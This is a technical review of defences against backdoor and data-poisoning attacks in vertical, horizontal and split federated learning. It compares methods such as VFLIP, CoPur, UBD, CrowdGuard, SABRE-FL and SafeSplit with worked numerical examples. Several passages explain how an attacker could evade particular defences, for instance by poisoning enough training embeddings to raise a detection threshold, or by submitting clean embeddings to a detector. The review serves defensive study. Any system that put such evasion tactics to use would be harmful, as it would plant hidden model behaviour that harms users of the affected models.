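VFLIP does not need a separate clean dataset, but poison in the training embeddings can raise its threshold. If the attacker has put its trigger on a tenth of the target class, the honest embeddings don't show which examples have it. The autoencoder will probably predict something close to a clean embedding for the whole class, so the poisoned examples get high scores in training too. Suppose clean scores average 5 with a standard deviation of 1, and triggered ones score 20. Without poison the threshold is 7. It rises to about 8.7 if 1% of the attacker's embeddings are poisoned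 and to 12.6 if 5% are. At 20% it passes 20, and the server would no longer catch the trigger. An attacker who poisons only one class cannot reach 20% if the dataset has ten equal classes, but could if it has two.

Zhao and colleagues nevertheless classify VFLIP among defences that rely, "explicitly or implicitly", on clean reference embeddings. The two accounts are compatible because the training embeddings can contain triggers, but only beside embeddings from the target class. If triggers also appear beside embeddings from other classes, the autoencoder may learn that pairing as normal. Cho and colleagues tested an attacker who exploits this.

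### How VFLIP counts votes

VFLIP uses voting to decide which of two mismatched embeddings is false. Each of the other N − 1 embeddings can contribute one vote against participant *i*'s embedding, hᵢ, and the server flags hᵢ if it receives more than N/2 votes. Because the threshold is based on N but only N − 1 votes are available, the rule is stricter than an ordinary majority in small groups.

| Participants | Possible votes | Votes needed |
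|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 (impossible) |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 8 | 7 | 5 |
| 16 | 15 | 9 |

With two participants, a common set-up in experiments, the server can never flag anything. The bank and insurer example is such a case if the bank also supplies features. However, Zhao and colleagues report strong detection by VFLIP on a vehicle dataset with two participants, so their version presumably counts votes differently.

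Cho and colleagues' main experiments used four participants, one of them an attacker, so the rule needed all three honest embeddings to vote against the triggered one. Their harder experiments used eight participants, including three attackers who acted together. The attackers' triggers occurred together in training, so one attacker's triggered embedding should predict another's quite well and produce no vote against it. The rule therefore needs votes from all five honest embeddings.

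Suppose each honest embedding votes correctly 90% of the time. If their errors were independent, the server would flag 73% of triggered embeddings with three voters and 59% with five. The errors are not independent, since all the voters judge the same embedding, so the true rates would lie between these figures and 90%. Requiring a unanimous vote also makes false alarms less likely. On an attacked query with four participants, the attacker's embedding may well vote against each honest one, because it predicts target-class embeddings for everyone. But the server would flag an honest embedding only if both of the other honest participants also voted wrongly.

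VFLIP uses one threshold for all the votes against a participant, although some of the others predict its embedding much better than the rest. As a result, it can miss triggers that a separate threshold for each pair of participants would usually catch. For example, suppose one neighbour's predictions are off by 4 on average and those of two more distant participants by 8, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The pooled threshold is then about 10.6. A trigger of length 6 raises the typical errors to about 7.2 and 10, so it usually gets no votes. With separate thresholds of 5 for the neighbour and 9 for the other two, it would usually get all three votes.

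### What the reconstruction does

After the vote, the server blanks out the flagged embeddings, feeds the rest to the autoencoder and passes the autoencoder's output to the top model. This output replaces every participant's embedding, even when the server flags none of them.

Because VFLIP rebuilds every embedding, it may still remove a trigger too small for the vote to detect. The published training procedure computes the loss only on the embedding the network has to predict, which is always hidden from it. The network is therefore not trained to copy visible embeddings unchanged, and it may lose the details of a small trigger when it rebuilds them.

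Reconstruction also makes the top model less accurate on clean data, because the model was trained on the original embeddings and the reconstructed ones lose some of what made a customer unusual. With four participants, VFLIP lowered clean accuracy by roughly 1.5 to 3 percentage points on average, depending on the dataset. A missed trigger might also do more damage than it would without reconstruction. The autoencoder uses the triggered embedding to rebuild the honest ones, and in its training data the trigger always appeared with target-class embeddings, so it could pull the other participants' embeddings towards the target class. That risk seems greatest with two participants, where the vote removes nothing and the attacker supplies half of the autoencoder's input.

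### CoPur changes as few participants' embeddings as possible

*CoPur* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022), an earlier method, also repairs embeddings with an autoencoder but doesn't need a vote. It addresses a different threat, in which one operator owns a set of sensors, such as those in a phone and a watch. The operator can protect them during training, so there is no backdoor, but an attacker may later take over some of them and send arbitrary embeddings.

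The server trains an autoencoder on uncorrupted embeddings, so that its encoder E and decoder D reproduce a clean combined embedding almost exactly: D(E(l)) ≈ l. Combinations that satisfy this form a small part of all possible ones, because the sensors observe the same person. When the server receives an embedding h in use, it looks for a clean combination l that differs from h in as few participants' parts as possible. An exact search would take too long, so it minimises the sum of the distances instead:

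minimise Σᵢ ‖hᵢ − lᵢ‖, subject to Σᵢ ‖[D(E(l)) − l]ᵢ‖ ≤ δ,

where δ is the error that the autoencoder makes on clean data. The server solves this by gradient descent for every query, which is slower than VFLIP's few passes through a network.

CoPur adds up the distances without squaring them, which limits the influence of a single corrupted value. Suppose three participants each send one number, and in clean data the three numbers are always equal. The server receives 2, 2 and 10. The sum |2 − x| + |2 − x| + |10 − x| is smallest at x = 2, so CoPur recovers the honest value. With squared distances, the answer would be the average, 4.7. If the attacker sent 100 instead of 10, the average would rise to 34.7, but CoPur would still return 2. Liu and colleagues note that the error can also grow with the size of the attack when an embedding is simply projected onto the nearest clean combination.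 If there are only two participants and they send 2 and 10, every x between those numbers gives the same sum, so CoPur has no basis for choosing one.

Real participants don't hold copies of the same data, so Liu and colleagues prove a more general condition. Take any two different clean combinations and let vᵢ be the difference between them in participant *i*'s part. If the autoencoder is exact, CoPur recovers the true embedding whenever

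Σ_{honest} ‖vᵢ‖ > Σ_{corrupted} ‖vᵢ‖

holds for all such pairs. Two customers must differ more in the honest participants' embeddings than in the attackers'. If the autoencoder is only approximate, the left side has to exceed the right by more than 2δ for combinations that are far apart, and the recovery is then approximate too.

Suppose the embeddings of a customer who defaulted and one who repaid differ by 3 for each of three honest participants and by 5 for the insurer. If the insurer sends the second customer's embedding in place of the first's, CoPur can make the four embeddings consistent by changing the insurer's by 5 or the honest ones by a total of 9. It makes the smaller change, which correctly restores the insurer's embedding. If the honest embeddings differ by only 1 each, changing them takes a total of 3, so CoPur wrongly changes them to match the insurer's.

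This also shows why CoPur needs attack-free training. If the autoencoder learned from poisoned data, it would treat a trigger alongside a repaid customer's honest embeddings as a clean combination. Suppose the trigger vector is 12 units from the defaulting customer's genuine embedding. Removing it would take a change of 12 units, while turning the three honest embeddings into those of a repaid customer would take only 9. CoPur would make the smaller change and so complete the attack. It fails in this example because the trigger is large, although a large trigger is easy for VFLIP's vote to catch.

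*RIP*, a later method that looks for anomalies participant by participant, points out that even with clean training, malicious changes close to the clean combinations may survive.

In Liu and colleagues' tests, CoPur did well under its own assumptions. On NUS-WIDE, one malicious participant out of four used the model's gradients to force the answer "grass". Accuracy on attacked inputs was 4.5% without a defence, 81.3% with projection onto the clean combinations and 83.7% with CoPur, so CoPur's more careful optimisation added little. On phone and watch sensors, where the model decides whether the user is sitting, CoPur averaged 79%, while projection averaged 54% and varied greatly between runs. In a different attack, compromised sensors reversed the signs of their embeddings and multiplied them by 10. CoPur's accuracy stayed very high with three of the ten sensors compromised but dropped clearly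 with four. The sensor test used data from a single user, with 465 test examples.

CoPur alters clean inputs less than VFLIP does. The *Supplemental Material for CoPur* proves that, without an attack, the optimisation returns the received embedding unchanged. The server still passes this embedding through the autoencoder before making a prediction, but the top model was trained on the autoencoder's outputs.

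### Comparing predictions instead of embeddings

The server can also check which class each embedding suggests. VFLMonitor, which Xu, Zhao and others published in 2025, detects attacks using each participant's top-k predictions, the k classes that the participant's features make most likely. According to Zhao and colleagues, k has to be tuned for each dataset and strongly affects the balance between correct detections and false alarms.

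A server could flag a query when the attacker's list of k classes shares no class with an honest participant's list. With k = 1, this rule catches most triggers, but it also raises false alarms, because two honest participants who each see half of a photograph will often list different classes. A larger k avoids those false alarms but makes it more likely that the attacker's list overlaps by accident and the trigger is missed. With ten classes and unrelated lists, the chance of no overlap is 90% for k = 1, 62% for k = 2, 29% for k = 3 and 7% for k = 4. For k = 2, it is 78% with eighteen classes, but with three classes the lists always overlap, so the rule would catch nothing. A server that has never seen the attack cannot measure which k works best.

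Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *General test-time backdoor detection in split neural network-based vertical federated learning*, use the model's response to a query to estimate how likely the query is to carry a trigger. Their detector uses two measures, Class Activation Probability and Class Activation Contribution. It relies on the strong tie between triggered examples and the target label, and on the different responses that clean and triggered examples produce. The idea is related to FILTER's use of the loss in training, since both methods rely on the trigger's effect on the model instead of an odd shape among the embeddings. Yuan and colleagues report high detection accuracy on tables and images.

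Zhao and colleagues say that both VFLMonitor and this detector need clean reference embeddings, which the server can get only from the participants it suspects.

### UBD reconstructs the trigger and retrains the top model

*Universal Backdoor Defense via Label Consistency in Vertical Federated Learning* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) presents UBD, a method that tries to disarm the backdoor once instead of inspecting every query. UBD runs after training and changes only the top model. It needs the saved training embeddings, their labels and a clean validation set with examples of every class. In the experiments, this set was a random 5% of the training data, or 2,500 images (about 250 per class) for CIFAR-10.

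UBD treats every class in turn as the possible target.

1. It takes the training examples with label m that the model also assigns to class m. Poisoned examples of the target class normally pass this test, while badly classified clean ones drop out.
2. It splits their combined embeddings into two clusters with k-means and treats the smaller cluster as the suspected poison.
3. It subtracts the average embedding of the clean validation examples in class m from the average of the suspected cluster. The result δ̂_m is a candidate trigger.
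4. It adds δ̂_m to the embeddings of validation examples from all the other classes, and counts how many of them the model now assigns to class m.

The class with the highest count becomes the suspected target. Testing the candidate on the model matters because k-means also splits clean classes. It might separate light birds from dark ones, for example, but the difference between them is unlikely to make the model classify trucks as birds. UBD compares the clusters' sizes only to choose the smaller one, and it doesn't need to judge their shape.

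Subtracting averages suits VILLAIN because the attack adds nearly the same vector v to every embedding it poisons. The natural differences between customers average out, leaving v. The validation set need not be perfectly clean. If a share ε of its target-class examples also carried the trigger, the estimate would be (1 − ε)v, or 0.9v for ε = 0.1. The method is less suited to an attack that replaces the whole embedding, because adding a vector to a genuine embedding doesn't produce the copied embedding that the attacker would send.

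**Retraining.** The server then trains the top model on the validation set, using a loss with four parts. The first keeps clean examples correct. The next lowers the probability of the suspected target class S when the trigger is present:

−log(1 − G_S(H + δ̂)),

where G_S is the top model's probability for class S and H is the combined embedding. Another part raises the probability of the true class y for the same triggered embedding and lowers that of its strongest rival. The last keeps the average and spread of the activations inside the top model close to their values from training, so that retraining on a small dataset doesn't change the model too much.

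Chen, Xiang and colleagues tested UBD with two participants, where VFLIP's vote, as published, cannot flag anything. They used VILLAIN and an older attack, LRB, in which the attacker swaps its embeddings of triggered examples with those of target-class examples. The server matches embeddings to labels by example number, so it might train on a triggered dog with the label of an aeroplane. This has the same effect as changing the labels, which the attacker cannot do.

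Against VILLAIN, the clustering step found every poisoned training example on CIFAR-10, NUS-WIDE and Imagenette, with no false alarms. On CINIC-10, it found 53% of the poisoned examples and wrongly flagged 44% of the clean ones, which is hardly better than chance. Against LRB, it found 60 to 91% of the poisoned examples, with false alarm rates from 2 to 46%.

Yet after retraining, VILLAIN's average success rate on CINIC-10 was just under 6%, perhaps because a rough trigger estimate is often good enough. The five runs seem to have varied a lot, since the standard deviation was 11 points. For example, four runs near 1% and one near 25% would give about the same average and spread. A bank trains its model only once, so its result could be much worse than the average.

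UBD also assumes that poisoned examples are a minority of the target class. If they are the majority, the smaller cluster is the clean one, and δ̂ will be close to zero. UBD always selects a target class, even for a model with no backdoor. Zhao and colleagues note that it also assumes a single target, so if an attacker had triggers for several classes, all but one would still work.

### Why most alarms may be false

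Experiments on methods that inspect queries usually measure hits and false alarms on separate sets of triggered and clean examples. In practice, an attacker may use its backdoor rarely, which creates a difficulty that does not arise in these experiments.

Suppose 1% of 10,000 loan applications carry a trigger, and a detector flags 95% of the triggered applications and 5% of the clean ones. It flags 95 of the 100 triggered applications and 495 of the 9,900 clean ones, so only 95 of its 590 flags, or about 16%, are correct. The table shows this share for other false positive rates, with the detector still catching 95% of triggered applications.

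| Triggered queries | 5% false positives | 1% false positives | 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 16% | 49% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 9% | 49% |

Improving the hit rate to 100% would raise the 16% only to 17%. The false positive rate matters far more, so the area under the ROC curve, which averages over all false positive rates, can make a detector look more useful than it is.

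The harm from false alarms depends on how the server responds. If it refuses to answer, five in six of the refused applicants are honest people whose records look unusual. If it rebuilds the embedding, as VFLIP does, it loses the insurer's real information about these applicants, and the prediction may change. UBD avoids false alarms on individual queries, but it sends every clean query through the retrained top model.

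Alarms are much more informative about a participant than about a single query. With a false positive rate of 5%, an honest participant would produce about 500 alarms in 10,000 queries, with a standard deviation of 22. The attacker in the example would produce 590, which is four standard deviations higher. The server can therefore be fairly sure that something is wrong with the insurer, even if it is unsure about any one applicant. To do this, it needs to know the normal alarm rate and have a detector that attributes each alarm to a participant.

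A server might also check the participant's computation directly. *On the Inference (In-)Security of Vertical Federated Learning* (Huang, 2025) proposes an audit that uses trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that can run a program without exposing its data. The server compares the participant's results with those from the protected area to see whether the participant ran its inference as expected. An unusual but honest customer should pass this test. The server wouldn't need to check every query. If it audited a random 1%, it would have a 95% chance of catching an attacker who sent 300 triggers. The audit requires special hardware and the participant's agreement to use it.

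### Blocking the target class is not the same as finding the right one

A ten-class model that classified every triggered image as "ship" would have an attack success rate of zero for the target "aeroplane", but it would still misclassify every triggered image that didn't show a ship.

The problem mostly disappears with two classes. If the bank's model no longer predicts "will repay" for a triggered customer who will default, it must predict "will default", which is correct. The only risk is that it now rejects triggered customers who would repay. With ten classes, blocking the attack still leaves nine possible answers, eight of which are wrong.

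UBD's results on Imagenette illustrate the difference. Both attacks had a 0% success rate in all runs, although the model misclassified 28 to 39% of clean images. Chance errors would normally put the attack success rate at about 3 or 4%. The retrained model seems to have learned to avoid the target class whenever the trigger is present, as the part of the loss that penalises that class would encourage. Another part of the loss trains the model towards the right answer, but Chen, Xiang and colleagues did not report how often the model gave it. Cho and colleagues also reported only clean accuracy and attack success for VFLIP. The exception is CoPur, whose reported accuracies measure correct answers on attacked inputs.

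How much a repair can restore also depends on what information still reaches the server. If the attacker replaces its embedding, the server never receives the attacker's real information about the customer. VFLIP and CoPur can only estimate the missing embedding from the other participants' embeddings, so the estimate adds no new information about the customer. If the other participants' features support an accuracy of 70%, the repair can recover at most about 70%. If the attacker instead adds a vector to its real embedding, the sum still contains the real information. A top model that had learned to ignore the added vector could still use that information, whereas VFLIP discards it along with the trigger.

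## How are activations used when participants send model updates instead of embeddings?

In horizontal federated learning, each participant sends the server updated model weights instead of embeddings. The server can measure the size of each update and clip those that are too large, but to get any activations, it has to run each submitted model on some data.

The server usually has no data to run the models on. The hospitals use federated learning because they can't hand over records, and random inputs are a poor substitute because a model's outputs on noise mean little. The server could send the models to the participants, who do have data. But weights reveal something about the data they were trained on, so each hospital could learn about the others' records. The work also grows with the square of the number of participants. If 20 participants each check all 20 models, they run 400 checks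 per round, and 100 participants would run 10,000.

Secure aggregation can make such checks impossible. In one version, participants add random numbers to their updates that cancel out in the total. Suppose three hospitals want to change a weight by 0.2, 0.1 and 0.9, and they add 5, −3 and −2. The server receives 5.2, −2.9 and −1.1, which add up to the correct total of 1.2, but it can't reconstruct the third hospital's model to test it. A defence can then examine only the merged model. *CrowdGuard* (Rieger, Krauß and colleagues, 2022) tested BaFFLe, a defence of this kind in which participants check the merged model's predictions on their own data. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor still worked 80% of the time. BaFFLe also has to discard the whole round when it detects an attack, because it can't identify the attacker.

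### Comparing models on the server's own data

*FLARE* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the server has some data. The server feeds the same examples to every submitted model and records the activations of the penultimate layer, the last one before the output. It then compares the models by a nearest-neighbour rule and treats a model as suspect if its activations have few close neighbours. *FLARE* uses activations because defences based only on weights were poor at detecting carefully made poison, a point that Wang, Zhang and colleagues repeat in a longer journal version. The original experiments covered two kinds of backdoor as well as attacks that simply damage the model.

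This comparison works only because all participants start each round from the same global model. Two networks trained separately can compute the same function with their neurons in a different order, so neuron 17 in one may not correspond to neuron 17 in the other. After a single round of training from the same model, the neurons still roughly correspond.

Rieger and colleagues object that a server-side dataset is impractical. They also object that an attacker who knows which layer the server inspects can keep that layer normal and hide the backdoor in others. Their method, CrowdGuard, therefore uses the participants' data and inspects every layer.

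### Participants inspect one another's models

An honest hospital has no triggered images, and a well-made backdoor leaves predictions on clean images unchanged. CrowdGuard relies on the hidden layers instead. Its premise is that a model can't learn the backdoor without changing how at least some neurons respond, even to clean inputs. In each round, every participant acts as a validator:

1. It runs its own examples through the global model and through each submitted model, and records the output of every layer.
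2. For each example and layer, it measures how far the submitted model's output has moved from the global model's. It does this with both Euclidean distance, which responds to size, and cosine distance, which responds to direction.
3. It divides each distance by the distance its own model moved, since it trusts its own model. It then subtracts 1 and squares the result, keeping the sign.
4. It averages these values within each class and uses principal component analysis to reduce them to one number per model.
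5. It tests whether the models above the median are distributed differently from those below it, and looks for outliers. If it finds a significant difference, it splits the models into two clusters, removes the smaller one and tests again.
6. When no significant difference remains, it votes on which models are clean.

The third step exaggerates small differences. Suppose the validator's own model moved 2.0 units on some layer, another honest model moved 2.2 and a poisoned one moved 3.0. The other two models' ratios to the validator's are 1.1 and 1.5, and their final values are 0.01 and 0.25. The poisoned model moved only 36% further than the other honest one, but its final value is 25 times as large.

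To protect privacy, the models travel encrypted and the checks run inside trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor. The server also merges the models inside one, instead of using secure aggregation. This hardware keeps the models secret, but a malicious participant can still corrupt its votes by feeding false data to its own protected area. Under a simple majority with 49 attackers among 100 voters, one mistaken vote by an honest participant would produce a tie, and two would produce a wrong decision. The server therefore clusters the lists of votes, drops the smaller cluster and adopts the most common list in the larger one.

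On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, CrowdGuard identified every poisoned and every clean model in nearly all settings, including one with 49 attackers among 100 participants and one where each participant had images of only one class. The exception was the first round of training from a randomly initialised model, when it accepted every model. This did no lasting harm because the backdoor did not work that early in training. Other defences did badly in the main test, where participants' data differed widely. Taking the median of the updates stopped the backdoor but left the model with 10% accuracy, no better than random guessing among ten classes.

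In these experiments, however, every malicious model had a backdoor that worked 100% of the time before merging. Rieger and colleagues argue that an attacker who disguises its model more heavily gets a backdoor too weak to survive averaging. That is plausible for one round, but several attackers could add a weak backdoor gradually over several rounds. Checking 20 models took each participant about 30 seconds per round in the protected area, or 13 seconds on an unprotected graphics processor. A few hospitals could manage this easily, but it would be a burden in a system with thousands of phones.

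### A detector trained on one set of photographs

*SABRE-FL* (2025) covers a special case where activations from different participants are directly comparable. The participants share CLIP, an OpenAI model that embeds images and text in the same space and classifies an image by finding the class name with the closest embedding. Each participant keeps CLIP frozen and tunes only a prompt, here four vectors placed before the class name, then sends it to the server. Because the image encoder never changes, a given image has the same embedding for every participant.

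In the attack, a quarter of the participants learn a faint noise pattern that moves image embeddings towards the text embedding of a target class. They add it to some of their training images and relabel them as that class. For the defence, the server makes its own triggered images in the same way from Caltech-101, a public set of photographs of everyday objects. It then trains a small network D to tell clean embeddings (0) from triggered ones (1). In each round, participant *k* also submits the embeddings z₁, …, zₙ of its images, and the server computes

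S_k = (1/n) Σⱼ D(zⱼ).

The server leaves out the prompts of the *m* participants with the highest scores, where *m* is the number of attackers it assumes. Averaging D's outputs over each participant's embeddings can separate attackers from honest participants even when D misclassifies some embeddings. If D flags 10% of clean embeddings and 90% of triggered ones, an attacker who poisons a quarter of its images scores 0.30 and an honest participant scores 0.10. But because the server always removes exactly *m* participants, each honest participant it removes by mistake can leave an attacker in.

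The stated assumption is that the embeddings z and z* of the same image without and with the trigger satisfy ‖z − z*‖ > ε for some ε > 0. This is too weak to justify the detector, which is never given both embeddings to compare. Suppose clean embeddings are single numbers spread evenly from 0 to 10, and the trigger adds 1. The two embeddings of each image are 1 apart, but only a tenth of the triggered embeddings fall outside the clean range. For the detector to work, the trigger's shift must be large compared with the natural spread, and in a similar direction for different images. *SABRE-FL* supports this empirically, reporting that a detector trained on Caltech-101 classified over 90% of embeddings correctly on five other datasets.

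The table shows attack success rates in per cent. FLAME is an older defence that clusters the updates, clips them and adds noise. In the last two columns, the first figure is the rate without a defence and the second is the rate with SABRE-FL.

| Dataset | No defence | FLAME | SABRE-FL | 32 participants | Very uneven data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 41.7 | 3.8 | 1.1 | 43.5 → 8.5 | not tested |
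| Pets | 16.3 | 7.8 | 4.4 | 25.9 → 7.2 | 12.8 → 7.3 |
| DTD (textures) | 34.8 | 8.7 | 6.8 | 46.8 → 14.1 | 12.6 → 11.1 |
| Aircraft | 93.9 | 16.4 | 7.6 | 89.9 → 24.7 | 81.3 → 89.6 |
| Food101 | 20.6 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 32.2 → 2.8 | 56.7 → 37.3 |

In the main test, SABRE-FL beat FLAME on every dataset, by 1.9 points or less on two of them and by almost 9 on Aircraft, and it lowered clean accuracy by at most 1.3 points. A small remaining attack success rate doesn't necessarily mean that an attacker got through. In one Aircraft test, the server removed every attacker, along with two honest participants, and 17.2% of triggered images were still classified as the target class. The trigger noise is designed to push CLIP's embedding towards that class, so it may work to some extent even with a prompt that nobody has poisoned.

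The results with 32 participants look more like the effect of missed attackers. For Pets and DTD, they match to the decimal the results of a separate test in which two attackers were deliberately left in.

### Does the detector transfer?

The detector transfers between photo datasets when the participants' data are fairly similar. When trained on Flowers instead of Caltech-101, it reduced attack success from 91.5% to 0.2% on Aircraft and from 20.6% to 2.2% on Food101.

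SABRE-FL is much less reliable when classes are unevenly divided between participants. As the division became more uneven, attack success on Aircraft was 0.1%, 33.0%, 4.4%, 83.9% and then 89.6%. These jumps suggest that the outcome depended on whether the server happened to exclude the right participants. An honest participant with a few unusual classes might score higher than an attacker, though the paper doesn't test this explanation. The paper still presents these results as evidence that the method is robust.

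There is also little evidence that the detector works against other kinds of attack. It learned from the same kind of noise that the attackers used. The tests varied the noise's strength and how long the attackers tuned it, but didn't include other kinds of trigger, such as a visible patch. An attacker could also avoid the detector by training its prompt on triggered images and submitting the embeddings of clean ones, because the server can't check that the embeddings come from the images used in training.

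### When participants train in turn

In U-shaped split learning, each participant runs the first layers (the head) and the last layers (the tail), and the server runs the layers in between (the backbone). Participants hold different examples, as in horizontal learning, but train one after another. When one finishes, it passes its head and tail to the next.

The server receives embeddings again, but they are harder to use than in vertical learning. Only one participant supplies an embedding for each example, so the server has no others to compare it with. The server also has no labels. Each participant changes the head, so embeddings from different turns come from different networks. The head may also be very small. In one ResNet-18 set-up, it had 9,536 of the network's 11.2 million parameters, so an embedding is still close to the raw image and contains little information about its class.

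Rieger, Pegoraro and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSplit*, therefore examine the backbone's weights instead of activations:

1. After each turn, the server saves the backbone and keeps the last N versions, where N is the number of participants.
2. It computes how each turn changed the weights and applies a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites a grid of numbers as a sum of slow and rapid waves. It keeps only the slow ones, the low frequencies.
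3. It scores each turn by its total distance from the N/2 + 1 most similar turns.
4. It computes a second score from a "rotational distance", meant to capture changes of direction.
5. It accepts a version if both scores are among the N/2 + 1 lowest. The next participant starts from the latest accepted version, with the matching head and tail.

For two neighbouring weights, the low frequency is essentially their sum and the high frequency is their difference. Raising both by 0.3 changes only the low frequency, while raising one and lowering the other by 0.3 changes only the high frequency. Rieger and colleagues cite research showing that networks change mostly at low frequencies early in training, and at high frequencies only later. A backdoor contradicts what the model has already learned, so they expect it to cause large low-frequency changes again.

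The second score may add less than its name suggests. The published formula subtracts the arctangent of the previous version's weights from the arctangent of the current weights. For small numbers, the arctangent is almost the number itself. If a weight goes from 0.10 to 0.12, the "angle" changes by 0.0198, nearly the same as the difference of 0.02. For small weights, the score would therefore mostly measure the size of the change, although Rieger and colleagues describe it as robust to scaling.

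The rule also rejects work from honest participants. With ten participants and no attack, a typical turn has a 60% chance of ranking among the six lowest on one score, and a 36% chance of doing so on both if the scores are independent. The server would therefore discard between 40% and 64% of turns, and probably more from participants with unusual data. At least two versions always pass, because two sets of six out of ten must overlap by at least two.

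In experiments with two attackers among ten participants, attack success fell to between 0 and 3.4% on five image datasets. On CIFAR-100 it fell from 93.3% to 0.1%, with almost no loss of accuracy. The largest accuracy loss was about four points, on CIFAR-10. Attackers who trained their models to keep either score low also failed.

### SecureSplit against SafeSplit

Dou and colleagues adapted SecureSplit, their filter for training embeddings, to this setting by placing it between the head and the backbone. They used ten participants with two attackers and the attack from the SafeSplit paper. The table shows the attack success rates they measured, in per cent, alongside SafeSplit's original results.

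| Dataset | No defence | SafeSplit | SecureSplit | SafeSplit, original paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94 | 32 | 4 | 0–0.3 |
| MNIST | 92 | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| CINIC-10 | 87 | 27 | 8 | not tested |
| Imagenette | 72 | 15 | 6 | not tested |

Dou and colleagues don't explain why SafeSplit did so much worse in their experiments. Each group found its own method better, so someone outside both groups needs to repeat the comparison.

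An embedding filter may not work as well in this setting. SecureSplit relies on most embeddings in a batch being clean, but here each batch comes from one participant, and an attacker can poison as much of its own data as it likes. Rieger and colleagues found that their attack was strongest when half of the attacker's data was poisoned.

Rieger and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 attack is also difficult for any such filter to detect. It relabels photographs of cars in front of striped backgrounds as birds. The images are unaltered, so their embeddings are those of real cars, and the false label never reaches the server. Dou and colleagues probably used the other CIFAR-10 attack, which adds a coloured rectangle. Without a defence, their attack succeeded 94% of the time, which is much closer to the 100% that Rieger and colleagues measured for the rectangle than to the 59% for the striped backgrounds.

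### Making participants check themselves

SafeSplit does not examine the head and tail, because the server has no access to them. In *ZORRO* (Sheybani, Rieger and colleagues, 2025), the participants inspect these parts. Each participant receives several earlier versions of the head and tail, trains from the most trusted one and adds its own version to the list. It then scores all the versions by their frequency content, deletes the most suspicious and passes on the rest.

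A malicious participant would want to skip this check, so each participant has to supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a computation was carried out correctly without revealing the data in it. If a proof fails, the others can identify and exclude the participant responsible. Sheybani and colleagues report attack success below 6%, and less than 10 seconds of extra computation for the participant with a million parameters. Unlike SafeSplit and CrowdGuard, the method doesn't assume that most participants are honest.

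The proof guarantees only that the participant ran the check. If an attacker can make a poisoned version score lower than an honest one, the protocol will delete the honest version and still produce a valid proof. The check also covers only the participant's own layers. In the ResNet-18 set-up from the SafeSplit paper, those layers hold about 0.13% of the parameters. The backbone holds the rest, and the attacker's gradients train it too.

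## Do the defences hold as image datasets get harder?

Researchers have tested the defences for vertical learning mostly on four image datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, CINIC-10 and Imagenette. The newer defences suppress backdoors about as well on the harder datasets as on the easier ones, though they sometimes reduce accuracy more. But all four datasets have only ten classes, and there are almost no results with more. Some of the defences compare examples within a class, so with more classes they would have far fewer examples to compare in each.

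### What makes a dataset harder

A dataset can be harder because it has more classes, larger images or more variation within each class. Low clean accuracy is a sign of difficulty but doesn't show its cause. The accuracies below are from the main experiments of Cho and colleagues, Dou and colleagues, Hu and colleagues, and Chen, Xiang and colleagues, with an attack but no defence.

| Dataset | Classes | Image size | Training images per class | Clean accuracy |
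|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 digits | 28 × 28, grey | about 6,000 | 93–99% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 animals and vehicles | 32 × 32, colour | 5,000 | 72–84% |
| CINIC-10 | the same 10 as CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32, colour | 9,000 | 57–75% |
| Imagenette | 10 from ImageNet | 224 × 224, colour | about 950 | 60–75% |

CINIC-10 has the same classes as CIFAR-10. It combines CIFAR-10's 60,000 images with 210,000 ImageNet photographs shrunk to the same size, so the images within a class vary more. In Cho and colleagues' experiments, average accuracy was 77% on CIFAR-10 and 64% on CINIC-10.

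An Imagenette photograph, at the size used in the experiments, has 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image. Yet accuracy on Imagenette was 74%, only about three points lower than on CIFAR-10. One reason is that Imagenette's makers chose classes that are easy to tell apart, such as golf balls, churches and garbage trucks. The full ImageNet competition set has 1,000 classes, including more than a hundred breeds of dog, and about 1.3 million training images. Imagenette has 9,469 training images, less than 1% as many. Good results on Imagenette therefore provide evidence about larger photographs, but little about ImageNet as a whole.

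Image size may also matter less to these defences than one would expect, because the server never receives the pixels. The detector works on embeddings from the bottom model, and these need not be longer for a large photograph than for a small image. Variation within a class matters more directly, because a trigger of a given size is harder to detect when clean embeddings already differ a lot.

Imagenette also has only about a fifth as many training images as CIFAR-10. This may hurt a defence that has to train its own network on the embeddings, even if the images themselves cause no problems.

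### Attack success on the four datasets

Three groups tested their defences against VILLAIN, which adds a nearly fixed vector to the attacker's embeddings. The SecureSplit and VFLIP tests had four participants, and the FILTER tests had two. The VFLIP rows are for an attacker who has to infer the labels. The last column gives the attack success rate that would be expected if the defended model ignored the trigger and spread its ordinary errors evenly over the nine wrong classes. All figures are percentages, and each arrow runs from the undefended model to the defended one.

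| Defence | Dataset | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Expected from errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureSplit | MNIST | 97 → 96 | 92 → 2 | 0.4 |
| SecureSplit | CIFAR-10 | 84 → 85 | 76 → 6 | 1.7 |
| SecureSplit | CINIC-10 | 65 → 67 | 73 → 4 | 3.7 |
| SecureSplit | Imagenette | 71 → 74 | 77 → 6 | 2.9 |
| VFLIP | CIFAR-10 | 76.8 → 75.2 | 87.0 → 3.2 | 2.8 |
| VFLIP | CINIC-10 | 63.7 → 62.3 | 75.7 → 3.7 | 4.2 |
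| VFLIP | Imagenette | 74.1 → 71.6 | 96.7 → 2.9 | 3.2 |
| FILTER | MNIST | 99.1 → 98.8 | 100 → 10.4 | 0.1 |
| FILTER | CIFAR-10 | 72.3 → 70.7 | 91.0 → 10.5 | 3.3 |
| FILTER | CINIC-10 | 58.1 → 56.5 | 93.6 → 3.9 | 4.8 |

None of the three defences gets steadily worse as accuracy falls. With VFLIP, attack success rates on all three datasets are about what ordinary errors would produce, so VFLIP had little left to remove.

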